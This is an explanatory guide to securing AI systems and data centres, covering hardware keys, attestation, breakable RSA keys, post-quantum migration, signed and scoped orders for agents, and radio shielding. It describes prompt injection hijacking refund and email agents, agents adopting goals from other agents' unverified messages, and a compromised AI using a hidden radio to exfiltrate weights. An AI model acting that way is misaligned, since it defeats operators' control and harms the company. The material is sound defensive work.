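A thief who copies a private key from a disk can use it anywhere until someone revokes it or it expires. A security chip makes copying much harder because it generates the key pair internally and releases only the public key. When software needs a signature, it sends the data to the chip, which signs it and returns the result. Many computers have such a chip on the main board, called a Trusted Platform Module (TPM). A hardware security module (HSM) is a larger device that does the same job for many machines.

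An intruder who controls the computer can still get signatures from the chip, but only until staff disconnect the computer, whereas a copied key would keep working. Some security keys also require a person to press a button for each signature, which prevents malicious software from using them unnoticed but makes them unsuitable for an agent that works overnight.

An attacker with access to a chip can sometimes do lasting harm even though the key never leaves it. RSA, a public-key method, is normally used with padding, fixed extra data that the signer adds to a message before signing, but some chips will also sign raw numbers without it. Researchers in San Diego and Nancy showed in 2026 that someone who can request enough raw signatures can later forge one on a message the chip never signed. They did this for a 1024-bit key with 1,380 core-years of computing (a core-year is one processor core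 running for a year). Root.cz's *RSA je méně bezpečná, než se myslelo* compares this with 500,000 to a million processor-years for working out the private key.

Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, notes that the idea behind the attack dates from 2007 and that most uses of RSA include padding. According to Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography*, the attack also needs billions of signatures. That makes it easy to notice on a monitored service but harder on an unmonitored HSM. iXBT's *Устаревшее шифрование раскрыто за секунды* (2026) reports that AI agents at Google DeepMind then found that padding gives no extra protection if the attacker controls about half or more of the signed block. An operator should turn off raw signing, limit how many signatures each program can request, and block sandboxes from accessing the chip.

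### Remote attestation

A security chip can also report which software its machine has started. Suppose a company wants to send encrypted model weights to a server, and to release the decryption key only if the server is running approved software. The process has six steps:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer gives the chip a private key and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, a small program that nobody can alter computes a hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and so on.
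3. The chip combines each hash with the value it already holds: new value = H(old value, hash of the next program). Software can add to this record but can't erase an earlier entry without restarting the machine.
4. The company's verifier sends the server a nonce.
5. The chip signs the nonce together with the recorded value.
6. The verifier checks the certificate, the signature and the nonce, then compares the recorded value with a list of approved ones. If everything matches, it releases the decryption key.

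Without the nonce, an intruder could save a report from before the break-in and present it afterwards. The nonce doesn't prevent a relay attack, in which a compromised server forwards the nonce to a healthy one and returns the healthy server's report. To prevent this, the approved software creates a fresh encryption key pair and has the chip include the public key in the signed report. The verifier encrypts the decryption key with that public key, so only the healthy server can read it.

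Even a fresh report describes only what the machine loaded, not whether an intruder has since exploited a flaw in the approved software. Like a workload certificate, the report doesn't cover an agent's prompt, so a hijacked agent still passes. Every software update changes the recorded value, so staff have to keep the approved list current and remove old versions with known flaws.

### Accelerators that do not trust their hosts

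An accelerator usually depends on an ordinary computer, called the host, to start it, load its programs and pass it data. If accelerators also relied on their hosts to identify other accelerators, an intruder on one host could impersonate an accelerator and receive part of a model's weights.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues removes the host from this decision. Each accelerator in a Weight Enclave has an identity key, which the manufacturer might embed permanently in the chip, and the host cannot read the chip's key storage. Accelerators use this hardware to authenticate each other cryptographically before exchanging data. They can also sign a record of their own start-up, so that a data provider can check the firmware (the software that controls the chip) before sending anything sensitive. The data arrives encrypted. The accelerator blocks the host's access to its memory before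 decrypting the data, and encrypts the results before restoring access.

Current chips do not meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, memory isolation and code verification depend on a protected area of the host's main processor, so a flaw there could undermine both. Commercial designs also are not meant to resist physical attacks. An accelerator has to decrypt data to compute with it, so someone with the right equipment and enough time alone with the chip might be able to read it. The draft calls for tamper protection around the computing cores and memory, possibly including circuits that erase sensitive data when they detect an intrusion.

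An attacker could also extract data by combining several individually authorised operations. Thiergart and colleagues consider Ascend-CC promising, a 2024 research design that excludes the host processor from the trusted hardware and checks the sequence of tasks. But new security features take years to reach a chip, and Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) note that there is still no standard criterion for building protected environments on accelerators. In the meantime, buyers can test a sample of accelerators, as the draft requires, to check that they reject unsigned firmware and produce valid reports. Buyers have to rely mainly on locked rooms and guards to prevent physical attacks.

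### Keys that become breakable

Hardware can't protect a private key that someone can calculate from the public one. An RSA public key contains the product of two large secret prime numbers, and anyone who can factor the product can calculate the private key. The best general method for ordinary computers, the number field sieve, takes time that grows roughly as exp(1.92 (ln N)^(1/3) (ln ln N)^(2/3)), where N is the product. Factoring therefore gets much harder as keys get longer, but cheaper computing and better software can make it less expensive at any given key length.

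In 2020 a team factored an 829-bit number using about 2,700 core-years of computing. On 3 September 2026, Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with the help of AI programming agents. This took about two weeks and 4,900 GPU-days (days of computing on one graphics processor), worth about $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti* (2026). Lu used the known method but cut the cost of its most expensive stage by a factor of about ten. Later that month, Steve Weis of Anthropic factored the 896-bit number RSA-896 using Claude and up to 2,048 graphics processors, according to Freedom Bunker's *After Musk Says He Has "Heard This From A Few People"* (2026).

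By the formula above, a 1024-bit key is about 80 times harder to factor than Lu's number. Factoring one would cost roughly $33 million and take roughly 390,000 GPU-days, or under six weeks on 10,000 GPUs. This is a rough estimate, because the final stage is hard to divide among many machines. It agrees with Weis's view, reported in PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), that many organisations with large fleets of GPUs could now break 1024-bit keys. Google DeepMind's agents also cut the average cost of breaking each further 1024-bit key by a factor of 30 compared with earlier techniques, so an attacker with several targets would pay less for each.

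Operators should stop accepting 1024-bit RSA keys everywhere, including in old management controllers and door systems. A 2048-bit key is about a billion times harder to factor than a 1024-bit key, so the factoring records do not put it at risk.

A long key can still be weak if the software that generated it was faulty. Trail of Bits' *Factoring "short-sleeve" RSA keys with polynomials* (2026) describes real keys whose secret primes contained long, regularly spaced runs of zeros, which made the keys easy to factor. A bug in a file-transfer program produced many of them. An operator can use badkeys, a free service, to check existing public keys for known faults of this kind.

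### Moving to post-quantum algorithms

A large quantum computer could break RSA, and the elliptic-curve methods that have replaced it in many systems, at any practical key length. No such machine exists yet. In 2024 NIST published standards for algorithms meant to resist quantum attacks, including ML-KEM for agreeing on a shared key and ML-DSA for digital signatures. A US executive order requires important government systems to adopt post-quantum key agreement by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031, according to Ars Technica's *White House drastically shortens deadline for dropping quantum-vulnerable crypto* (2026).

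Key agreement is more urgent because an eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once the technology exists. The cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, quoted in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026), considers this mainly a concern for long-term secrets, and less so for short-lived logins. A recorded response to an old login challenge is useless even to someone who can now calculate the key. Model weights sent between sites therefore need the new algorithms before an agent's one-hour certificate does.

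Firmware signatures are an exception because a chip may carry the public key for checking its firmware for ten years, and often nobody can replace it. Anyone who worked out the matching private key could sign malicious firmware that the chip would accept. The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 that buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could lead to "costly hardware replacement" (The Block, *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research*, 2026). From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. A company ordering accelerators or servers now should ask the supplier which signature method the firmware uses.

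The new algorithms may have weaknesses too. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by unreleased Claude models, that in theory solves some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA faster than earlier methods. At the key sizes people use, it is far slower than existing attacks. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that a review group of 21 cryptographers put the number of quantum operations needed at 302 digits or more. The group expects the attack to improve but doesn't know whether it will ever become practical.

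The group still advises organisations to adopt the new standards. Its other recommendations include choosing the highest security level each application can support and combining methods that use different mathematics, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*. For example, a TLS connection can derive its encryption keys from both an elliptic-curve secret and an ML-KEM secret, so an attacker has to break both.

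US agencies also say that AI companies have disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. The agencies see no immediate and widespread threat and have not named the algorithms. British officials say these discoveries are separate from Anthropic's published work, according to IBTimes UK's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and AI Firms Issue Joint Statement Backing Post-Quantum Encryption* (2026).

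A builder therefore can't know which algorithm will need replacing next, and should make all of them replaceable. In its advisory, the NSA emphasizes the ability to replace algorithms as much as their strength (Otto, 2026, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*). To prepare for this, the operator adds the algorithm and key length to the list of links, buys devices with spare memory and processing power, and practises changing an algorithm on a test system.

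### Links that carry nothing back

Challenge-response authentication can't work across a data diode or a broadcast, because either the challenge or the answer would have to travel against the one-way flow. A digital signature still works, but it doesn't show that the message is new.

A counter solves part of the problem. The sender numbers each message and signs the number along with the contents. The receiver stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message whose number isn't higher. If an intruder records message 17 and sends it again, the receiver rejects it. If message 19 arrives straight after 17, the receiver can detect that 18 is missing. The stored number has to survive a restart. If staff restore the receiver from last week's backup, it will accept repeats of messages sent since then.

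A counter does not reveal a delay. An intruder who controls the sending side of the link could hold back order 18 until the next day, and the receiver would still accept it if no later order had arrived. If messages also carry a signed timestamp, the receiver can refuse any that are more than 60 seconds old, which limits the delay to a minute plus any error in the clocks. But someone who can set the receiver's clock back can make an old message look recent, so the receiver should check both the time and the counter.

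Timestamps and counters don't fully replace a challenge. Someone who has access to the signing key for an hour can sign orders with next month's dates and high counter values, then send them next month. An unpredictable challenge would prevent this. The operator can reduce the risk by keeping the signing key in an HSM that adds the time and counter itself, so that the person requesting a signature can't choose them.

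Post-quantum signatures are also much larger. An ML-DSA signature is 2,420 to 4,627 bytes, compared with 64 for a common elliptic-curve method. This is negligible for a software update but may be many times the size of a log entry, so a sender would sign log entries in batches. Staff may have to visit the receiver to replace the public key stored on it, unless it already accepts signed key updates.

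The receiver also can't ask why a link has gone quiet. The sender can transmit a signed message every minute, even with nothing to report, so that a gap indicates a fault or an attack. Because an intruder could block an order to stop work, the operator can also make permission to run expire. If a cluster pauses whenever ten minutes pass without a fresh signed permission, blocking the link can interrupt the work but can't keep it going.

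## Verifying who gives an AI system instructions

An agent that answers a company's email may have a mutually authenticated TLS connection to the mail server. This connection doesn't verify who wrote each message, and the server regularly delivers email from strangers.

The same gap affects almost everything an agent reads, because authenticating the source doesn't establish who wrote all of the content. A website may have a valid certificate, but anyone could have written the reviews on it. If a colleague forwards a supplier's message with the note "please deal with this", the colleague's login authenticates the note but not the supplier's new bank details. A progress report from another agent may come from a workload with a valid certificate and still repeat an order that the other agent found on a web page.

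All of this reaches the model as one long text. Rashidi describes a proposal that traces the problem to the transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. A transformer processes tool descriptions and user instructions as the same kind of token (a word or part of a word), although they have different implications for security. The runtime can label each source, and developers can train models to give some labels more weight. But the labels are also text, and training only makes the model less likely to follow the wrong source.

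### Why a password in the prompt is weak

An operator might try to solve this by giving the model a password. For example, the operator could use the prompt to instruct the model to obey only orders that begin with the word "heron".

The model has nowhere to keep a password secret. A hostile web page could get the model to repeat it, and copies also end up in conversation logs. Anyone who sees a genuine instruction can copy its password onto a false one. Nothing forces the model to require the password either, so an attacker might get past the check by claiming that the password changed that morning.

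Replacing the password with a challenge helps only a little. To check the answer, the model would need a key in its context, and it could leak the key as easily as the password. The model might also generate predictable challenges, or accept a claim that the security team has already done the check.

People can also give their passwords to an agent by mistake. MCP's elicitation feature lets an agent ask the user for more information during a task. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, warns that an agent could request a user's credentials this way and then use them to impersonate the user.

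A separate program, the verifier, should therefore do the check. It holds the keys and applies the same rules whatever the text contains. The verifier also has to control what the agent may do, because the model will still read unverified material.

### One signed instruction, from the key to the model

Suppose a ticket company has cancelled a concert and wants an agent to refund up to 300 customers. An operator writes an order with these fields:

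- Issuer: the operator's key
- Recipient: refund agent 2
- Task: refund customers who ask for their money back
- Scope: the refund tool, for that concert's orders only, to the original card, at most €40 per order and €12,000 in total
- Expiry: 18:00 today
- Counter: 58

The order then passes through five steps:

1. The operator reviews the fields in a signing program and presses the button on a hardware key, which signs them all together.
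2. The order travels by email, chat or any other route. Someone along the way can delay or discard it, but changing €40 to €400 would make the signature invalid.
3. The verifier, which runs outside the agent's sandbox, checks the signature and confirms that this operator may order refunds. It also checks the recipient and the expiry time, and that 58 is higher than the last number it accepted from this operator. It stores the new number before going further, so a crash cannot make the order run twice.
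4. The verifier passes the scope to the runtime and the task to the model.
5. The model reads customers' emails and outputs refund calls. The runtime checks each call against the scope, deducts the amount from the total and refuses any call after 18:00.

If a customer's email tells the agent to send €400 to a different card, the model may output that call, but the runtime will refuse it. The scope limits the damage a hijacked agent can do, but the agent could still refund customers who never asked for a refund. Without the recipient field, someone could send a copy of the order to refund agent 1, whose verifier keeps its own counter, and the company might pay twice.

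If several copies of the agent share one order, they can together exceed its spending limit. For example, if ten copies check the balance at the same moment, each may find €40 left and spend it, exceeding the limit by €360. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) prevents this by checking the limit and reserving the money in one indivisible step, then issuing a credential that works only once. It also checks at each use that the authority behind an order is still current, so an order signed at nine would stop working if the company removed the operator's permission at noon.

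Signing is probably the weakest step. Most hardware keys have no screen, so malicious software on the operator's laptop could display one order and send a different one to the key. Using a signing device with its own screen reduces this risk, as does having a second person check the order on another machine.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

Suppose the refund agent asks a second agent to handle 50 requests in German. The second agent needs less authority than the first. Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without contacting the issuer.

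The refund service has a secret key k and gives the first agent the tag t₀ = MAC(k, "order 58"). To add a restriction, the agent uses the current tag as the key for the next one:

t₁ = MAC(t₀, "German requests only")
t₂ = MAC(t₁, "at most €2,000")

It gives the second agent the order number, the two restrictions and t₂, but keeps t₀ and t₁. The refund service recomputes the chain from k and applies every restriction in it. The second agent can add more limits but cannot remove the €2,000 one, because that would require t₁, which it cannot feasibly compute from t₂. CAPMAS, a system surveyed in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), combines macaroons with a step that chooses the scope from the meaning of the task. People then don't have to write every restriction by hand, but misreading the task could make the scope too broad.

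Anyone who has a macaroon can use it, as with an API key. A standard called Demonstrating Proof of Possession reduces the harm if such tokens are stolen by making the client sign each request with its own private key, so the token alone is not enough. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens.

Withdrawing an agent's authority is harder when it comes from several sources. If two managers have each authorised the same reporting agent, one may withdraw permission while the other still needs the reports. VERA, another system in the survey, lets an agent keep its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. To stop a compromised agent, the company therefore has to revoke every chain.

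An agent can also sign its messages, but the signature shows only which agent sent a message, not where that agent got its goal. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that during the July incident some agents adopted goals from other agents' unverified messages. The company is now training its models to distrust unauthorised instructions.

The training should make this behaviour rarer, but even a suspicious model cannot reliably tell which instructions are authorised unless other software verifies them. A safer runtime treats every message from another agent as information, and lets it expand the receiving agent's permissions only if it carries a token that traces back to an operator's order. Every agent in the chain has to take part, because a single unverifiable agent undermines verification for all the agents after it, as a proposal that Rashidi reviews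 shows formally.

### Recording which agent acted, and for whom

Many people let an agent log in with their own account. As FedScoop's *The zero-trust controls federal agencies need for autonomous AI* points out, the log may then show that an employee's account opened a file, but not whether the employee or the agent opened it.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes letting outside services verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, which person it is acting for, and what that person has allowed it to do. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets people give a program limited access to an online account without revealing their password. The main change, described in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), is that the access token names both the user and the agent. A bank could then let the customer make payments but restrict the agent to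 reading balances, or cut off the agent without locking out the customer.

As of late 2026, some of the necessary standards are complete. OAuth 2.0 is widely used, and an extension called Rich Authorization Requests lets a program ask for permission to make one €40 payment instead of payments in general. Others are still in development, including Transaction Tokens, which would carry the limits of the original request through a chain of programs. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, the Agent2Agent protocol covers endpoint authentication and broad scopes, but not permission for individual operations.

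Payment companies have their own protocols. According to *Provable Authority*, Google's Agent Payments Protocol records the user's permission in a signed mandate and uses a hash to tie the mandate to the contents of the transaction. Researchers have since proposed checks to ensure that each mandate can be used only once, even when several requests arrive at the same time. Visa has a protocol for authenticating agents to merchants, and OpenAI and Stripe have one for checkout.

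#### Signed web requests

Website operators also want to know which agents are visiting their sites. Browsers and other programs usually send a line of text identifying themselves, but anyone can copy it, and the IP addresses of rented cloud machines reveal little about who is using them. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes that agents sign their requests. Each request includes the web address where the agent's provider publishes its public keys. The site fetches the keys, checks the signature and can then apply rules to requests that carry that address, such as a limit on requests per minute.

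The signature is part of the request, so unlike mutual TLS, it can pass through a proxy that decrypts traffic. It must cover at least the site's name or the full address of the page. If it covers only the name, someone who records a request could reuse the signature for another page on the same site until the signature expires. Covering the full address prevents this, though an attacker could still repeat a request for the same page.

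A valid signature shows only that someone with a key published at that address signed the request. As Meunier and Major stress, it does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request. An agent with a bad reputation can also set up a new address, so the protocol mainly helps honest agents that want sites to recognise them. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published its first draft of the protocol on 1 September 2026. The draft is not a standard and expires on 5 March 2027.

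#### NIST's project

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, is working on how to apply existing identity standards to agents. The project began with a draft concept paper by Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, which drew more than 600 responses. In October, the team published ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026).

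According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST's principles give every agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and keep its access minimal, temporary and revocable. They also separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try, and require a record of its actions that it cannot alter. NIST states that "guardrails alone are insufficient". One threat it considers is the confused deputy attack, in which someone without permission tricks a program that has permission into misusing it.

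NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. It plans demonstrations and a practice guide with example systems, but the project was still collecting comments in late 2026, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies must now use for AI.) Companies building agents now can follow the principles but have no finished NIST design to copy.

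### Cloned voices and faces

A company that uses signed orders still needs a way to help an operator who has lost a hardware key. An impostor can exploit this by phoning the help desk in the operator's voice and asking staff to register a new key. Real-time voice conversion software changes the impostor's voice as they speak, so they can respond to whatever the staff member says. Similar software can change a face on a video call.

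*DF-Captcha* (2022) proposed using a recorded message to give suspicious callers a task that is easy for a person but difficult for the cloning software. A detector would then check the response for distortion. The method is related to cryptographic challenge-response authentication, but it depends on the limits of current software rather than on a secret key.

*Deepfake CAPTCHA* (2023) tested the idea on voice calls, with tasks such as humming a tune. The system checks whether the sound is realistic, whether the caller performed the right task within the time limit, and whether the voice matches the one from earlier in the call. The last check is meant to catch an impostor who switches off the cloning software during the task. Accuracy ranged from 91% to 100%, depending on the task, compared with 71% for the best detector without a challenge. In a separate study with 41 volunteers, most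 could not tell real voices from cloned ones.

*PITCH* (2024) was a larger experiment, with 18,600 genuine recordings of 100 people performing 20 kinds of challenge and 1.6 million fakes made with voice-cloning software. With the challenges, a detector rated a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine sample 88.7% of the time. On a smaller, harder set with equal numbers of real and fake samples, people working alone were wrong 27.4% of the time and the software alone 12.3%. People who saw the software's warnings but made the final decision themselves were wrong 15.5% of the time.

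An error rate of 12.3% is too high for a help desk to rely on. If one call in 1,000 is fake and the software makes mistakes equally often on real and fake calls, it would wrongly flag about 123 genuine callers for every impostor who calls. An impostor who called ten times would have about a 73% chance of passing at least once, if the attempts were independent. The voice-cloning software in these experiments dates from 2024 or earlier. Newer software can probably perform more of the tasks, so defenders would have to keep finding new ones.

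The alternatives don't depend on how the caller sounds or looks.

| Method | What an impostor needs | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the voice or face | A recording and cloning software | Many people can't tell the difference |
| Live challenge | Software that can perform the task, or several attempts | Flags many genuine callers |
| Calling back on a known number | Control of the operator's phone or number | Fails if staff use a number the caller gave them |
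| Two approvers with hardware keys | Two stolen keys, or two people who believe the same story | Slower, and both approvers must be available |

Calling the operator back is a reasonable check for routine requests. It takes little effort, and even a perfect clone doesn't defeat it, because the call goes to the real operator's phone. But an attacker can sometimes persuade a phone company to move the operator's number to another phone, so registering a new key should also require two approvers. At least one approver should call back or meet the operator in person, since otherwise an impostor could convince both with the same video call. A live challenge is most useful as an extra warning on calls that staff already find suspicious.

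### When a signed order is harmful

A valid signature shows that someone used an authorised key, but not that the order is wise or lawful, or that the person gave it freely. An employee might sign a harmful order out of malice, by mistake or because someone is threatening their family, and the signature would look the same in every case.

This is a good reason not to treat a signature as sufficient, but signatures are still useful. Without them, anyone who can get text in front of the model might be able to give it orders. Requiring signatures means an attacker has to obtain a key or influence one of a short list of people, and investigators can see whose key signed the order.

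The company can then limit what one signature can do. An order above a certain value could need a second signature from someone in another department, who is less likely to share a manager with the first signer. An order that nobody can undo, such as deleting a customer database, could wait for 24 hours while the system notifies several people who can cancel it. The wait also gives a threatened employee time to get help, though it works poorly in emergencies.

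Some alarm systems accept a duress code, a second PIN that appears to work normally but silently calls for help. A signing device could offer the same feature, so that when someone enters the duress code, the verifier accepts the order without carrying it out. This is useful, but a frightened person may not dare to use the code, and an attacker who knows about it may demand proof that the order was carried out.

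Requiring approval for everything would be a mistake, because people stop reading frequent prompts. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which an attacker repeatedly sends a user login prompts until the user approves one to make them stop. An operator could instead approve a plan at the start of a task, and the runtime would require further approval only if the agent needed to go beyond the plan.

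Developers can also train the model to refuse harmful orders, even signed ones. This might stop a harmful order that both approvers missed, but the model might also refuse legitimate work, and an attacker could write text to make it do so. The damage is smaller if a refusal only pauses the task and refers it to a person, without giving the agent any new permissions. Software outside the model has to carry out stop orders, because they should not depend on the model's agreement. One signature should be enough for a stop order, since a false stop usually wastes only a few hours of work, but an order that widens an agent's permissions should need two.

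None of these measures helps if everyone with authority in the company agrees on a harmful order, because those people control the list of keys and can raise any limit. Preventing that would require someone outside the company to have a say, for instance a regulator or a major customer who holds one of the required keys.

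## Blocking radio and laser links at a fixed site

Certificates, proxies and signed orders protect links that the operator knows about. A working Wi-Fi chip in a newly delivered server adds a link that bypasses every switch and firewall in the building. An AI system that gained control of the server's operating system could turn the chip on, and a receiver in the car park might pick up the signal.

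At a site that doesn't need radio, the operator has five jobs: remove the radio hardware, verify that none remains, shield the room, control what people carry in, and monitor the radio spectrum for anything the other four missed. Removal is the top priority because it is cheap and stops every signal the removed hardware could have sent, whereas shielding only weakens signals and monitoring only detects them. However, the shield has to be planned first because it must be in the architect's plans before there is any equipment to inspect.

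### Removing radios instead of switching them off

Badge readers, wireless keyboards, printers, thermostats, lighting controls and power equipment can all contain radios. In 2025, two people told Reuters that US experts had taken apart Chinese solar inverters and found communication devices that the product documents did not list. One of the two people said that some batteries also contained undocumented cellular radios, according to TechCentral, a South African news site. Both sources were anonymous, so it is hard to know how common such devices are, but the inspection should include batteries because data centres contain many of them.

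Someone can also add a radio to a server after it leaves the factory. US authorities have hidden location trackers in selected shipments of AI servers from Dell and Super Micro to catch smugglers, according to *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments* (Fortune, 2025). Some trackers were the size of a smartphone and others were much smaller. Most were in the packaging, but *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) reports that some were inside the servers. An honest buyer is unlikely to receive one of these trackers, but a hostile government or a criminal could use the same method.

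Disabling a radio in software leaves the hardware working, so an administrator, an update or a factory reset can turn it back on, as can an intruder or an AI system with administrator permissions. The chip also runs its own firmware, which the operating system can't fully check, so the displayed setting may not match what the chip is doing. Disabling the radio in the server's start-up firmware is somewhat stronger, but a management controller may be able to re-enable it remotely. Removing only the antenna leaves a chip that may still transmit weakly.

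Once a technician has removed the radio chip, no software can restore it, and a second technician can confirm the removal by looking. Removal is easy if the radio is on a plug-in card. If the radio is soldered to the main board, or is part of a chip that the server needs, the operator should buy a different model.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues requires wired connections throughout its protected rooms, but lets the operator choose whether wireless functions are "physically removed or disabled". Disabling them seems too weak for a standard meant to defend against the most capable states, unless it means permanently damaging the radio.

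To check a machine for radios, staff start with its documents. In the United States, a product with a transmitter usually has a registration number called an FCC ID, which staff can look up, but this finds only the radios that the manufacturer declared. To find others, technicians open the machine and compare it with photographs of one that engineers have examined completely. Thiergart and colleagues recommend X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests for critical hardware, both before first use and periodically afterwards. Technicians can also run the machine in a small shielded box with a receiver. Detecting no signal for a day is weak evidence that the machine has no radio, because a radio may transmit once a month or only after it receives a command.

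Inspecting a small sample can easily miss a few altered machines. If 4 servers in a shipment of 400 contain an extra radio, and technicians open 40 at random, they have about a 65% chance of missing all four. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would need to open about 210. It makes more sense to inspect every machine that will hold model weights.

### How strong a signal is at the fence

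Even a careful inspection may miss a transmitter, so the operator needs to know how much shielding would block its signal. Engineers calculate this with a link budget, which adds transmitter power and antenna gains and subtracts losses to work out whether a radio signal can be received.

Engineers work in decibels (dB) because the powers involved differ so much. The ratio of two powers p₁ and p₂ is 10 log₁₀(p₁/p₂) decibels, so 10 dB is a factor of 10, 20 dB is a factor of 100, and 3 dB is about a factor of 2. This lets them add gains and subtract losses instead of multiplying ratios. Power itself is usually given in dBm, or decibels relative to one milliwatt. A typical Wi-Fi transmitter sends 20 dBm, or 100 milliwatts. A receiver with a sensitivity of −90 dBm needs only a trillionth of a watt.

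Most of the loss comes from distance. Suppose a transmitter sends power p equally in all directions. At distance d, the power has spread over a sphere of area 4πd², so each square metre receives p/(4πd²). An antenna that receives equally well from every direction collects the power that falls on an area of λ²/(4π), where λ is the wavelength. The received power is therefore

pᵣ = p/(4πd²) × λ²/(4π) = p × (λ/(4πd))²

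In decibels, the loss is L = 20 log₁₀(4πd/λ). The wavelength is the speed of light divided by the frequency. Substituting this, with distance in kilometres and frequency in megahertz, gives

L = 32.44 + 20 log₁₀(distance in km) + 20 log₁₀(frequency in MHz)

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for radio and telecommunications, publishes the same derivation in *Calculation of free-space attenuation* (2024) and rounds the constant to 32.4. Frequency appears in the formula because a receiving antenna of this simple kind is smaller at shorter wavelengths, not because empty space absorbs high frequencies more than low ones.

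Suppose an inspection has missed a 20 dBm Wi-Fi transmitter at 2.4 GHz, and the nearest place an outsider could put a receiver is 100 m away. The loss is 32.44 − 20 + 67.6, or about 80 dB, so −60 dBm arrives. A receiver with −90 dBm sensitivity has 30 dB to spare. The outsider could also use a dish with a gain of 24 dBi, which collects 24 dB more than an antenna that receives equally from all directions. This raises the margin to 54 dB, and the shield has to remove at least that much.

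Distance can replace some of the shielding. Moving the fence from 100 m to 1 km away adds 20 dB of loss, so 34 dB of shielding would be enough against the same dish. If the outsider can rent an office 10 m away, the shielding has to provide 74 dB.

The formula assumes empty space. Ordinary walls weaken the signal further, but an operator shouldn't count on this without measuring it. Reflections can strengthen the signal. ITU notes that a perfectly conducting ground doubles the power, adding 3 dB, when the transmitting antenna is at ground level. A margin of 10 dB above the calculated figure is sensible.

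### Why a shield cannot prove that nothing gets out

The −90 dBm sensitivity applies to one kind of receiver at one data rate. Slower signals can be received at lower power. Every receiver picks up random noise in proportion to the range of frequencies it listens to. A slower signal can fit in a narrower range, or the sender can spend longer on each bit so that the receiver can average out the noise. Signals from navigation satellites reach the ground at about −130 dBm, 40 dB below the Wi-Fi receiver's limit, and a phone can read them because they carry only about 50 bits per second. Against a receiver that sensitive, the shield in the example would have to remove 94 dB instead of 54.

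Information theory limits the data rate to P/(N₀ ln 2) bits per second for any receiver and any signal design, where P is the received power and N₀ is the noise power per hertz of bandwidth. At room temperature, N₀ is about −174 dBm per hertz. The table applies this limit to the transmitter in the example, with the dish 100 m away. A terabyte is roughly the size of a large model's weights, and 256 bits is the length of a strong cryptographic key.

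| Shielding | Highest possible data rate | Time to send a terabyte | Time to send a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 dB | 91 million bits per second | 1 day | 3 microseconds |
| 80 dB | 910,000 bits per second | 100 days | 0.3 milliseconds |
| 100 dB | 9,100 bits per second | 28 years | 28 milliseconds |
| 120 dB | 91 bits per second | 2,800 years | 3 seconds |

Real receivers perform worse than this, and other people's Wi-Fi adds noise, so the true rates would be lower. Each additional 20 dB of shielding divides the rate by 100 but never brings it to zero. A 100 dB shield therefore protects well against the theft of model weights, but a key or a short message could leak through it, so the operator still has to remove the transmitter.

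### Shielded rooms

A shielded room is a closed metal box. A radio wave that hits the metal drives electric currents in it, and these reflect or absorb most of the wave. Even thin copper can stop most signals at Wi-Fi frequencies, though not slowly changing magnetic fields. A room usually leaks where the metal has a gap or something passes through it. A narrow slot, such as the gap around a badly fitting door, leaks badly once its length approaches half a wavelength, which is about 6 cm at 2.4 GHz and 1.5 cm at 10 GHz.

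Shielded doors usually have rows of springy metal contacts around the edge that press against the frame. The contacts wear out, bend and collect dirt. A US military building specification in the Whole Building Design Guide lists separate factory tests for whether a door carries a load, sags, closes properly and blocks radio waves. While the door is open, the room has almost no shielding on that side, so a busy room needs two doors with a small lobby between them and a lock that keeps at least one door closed.

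Any copper wire that passes through the wall acts as an antenna on both sides, so it needs a filter. A power filter lets through the mains current, which alternates 50 or 60 times a second, and blocks anything much faster. For data, optical fibre is simpler because glass doesn't conduct radio signals along its length, but the fibre still carries data, so it needs to be on the list of links like any other cable. The fibre enters through a narrow metal pipe called a waveguide. A radio wave with a wavelength much greater than the pipe's diameter loses about 30 dB for each diameter it travels, so a pipe 6 mm wide and 24 mm long removes about 120 dB at 10 GHz. Air vents use the same principle, with a honeycomb of small tubes.

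### Two standards that people confuse

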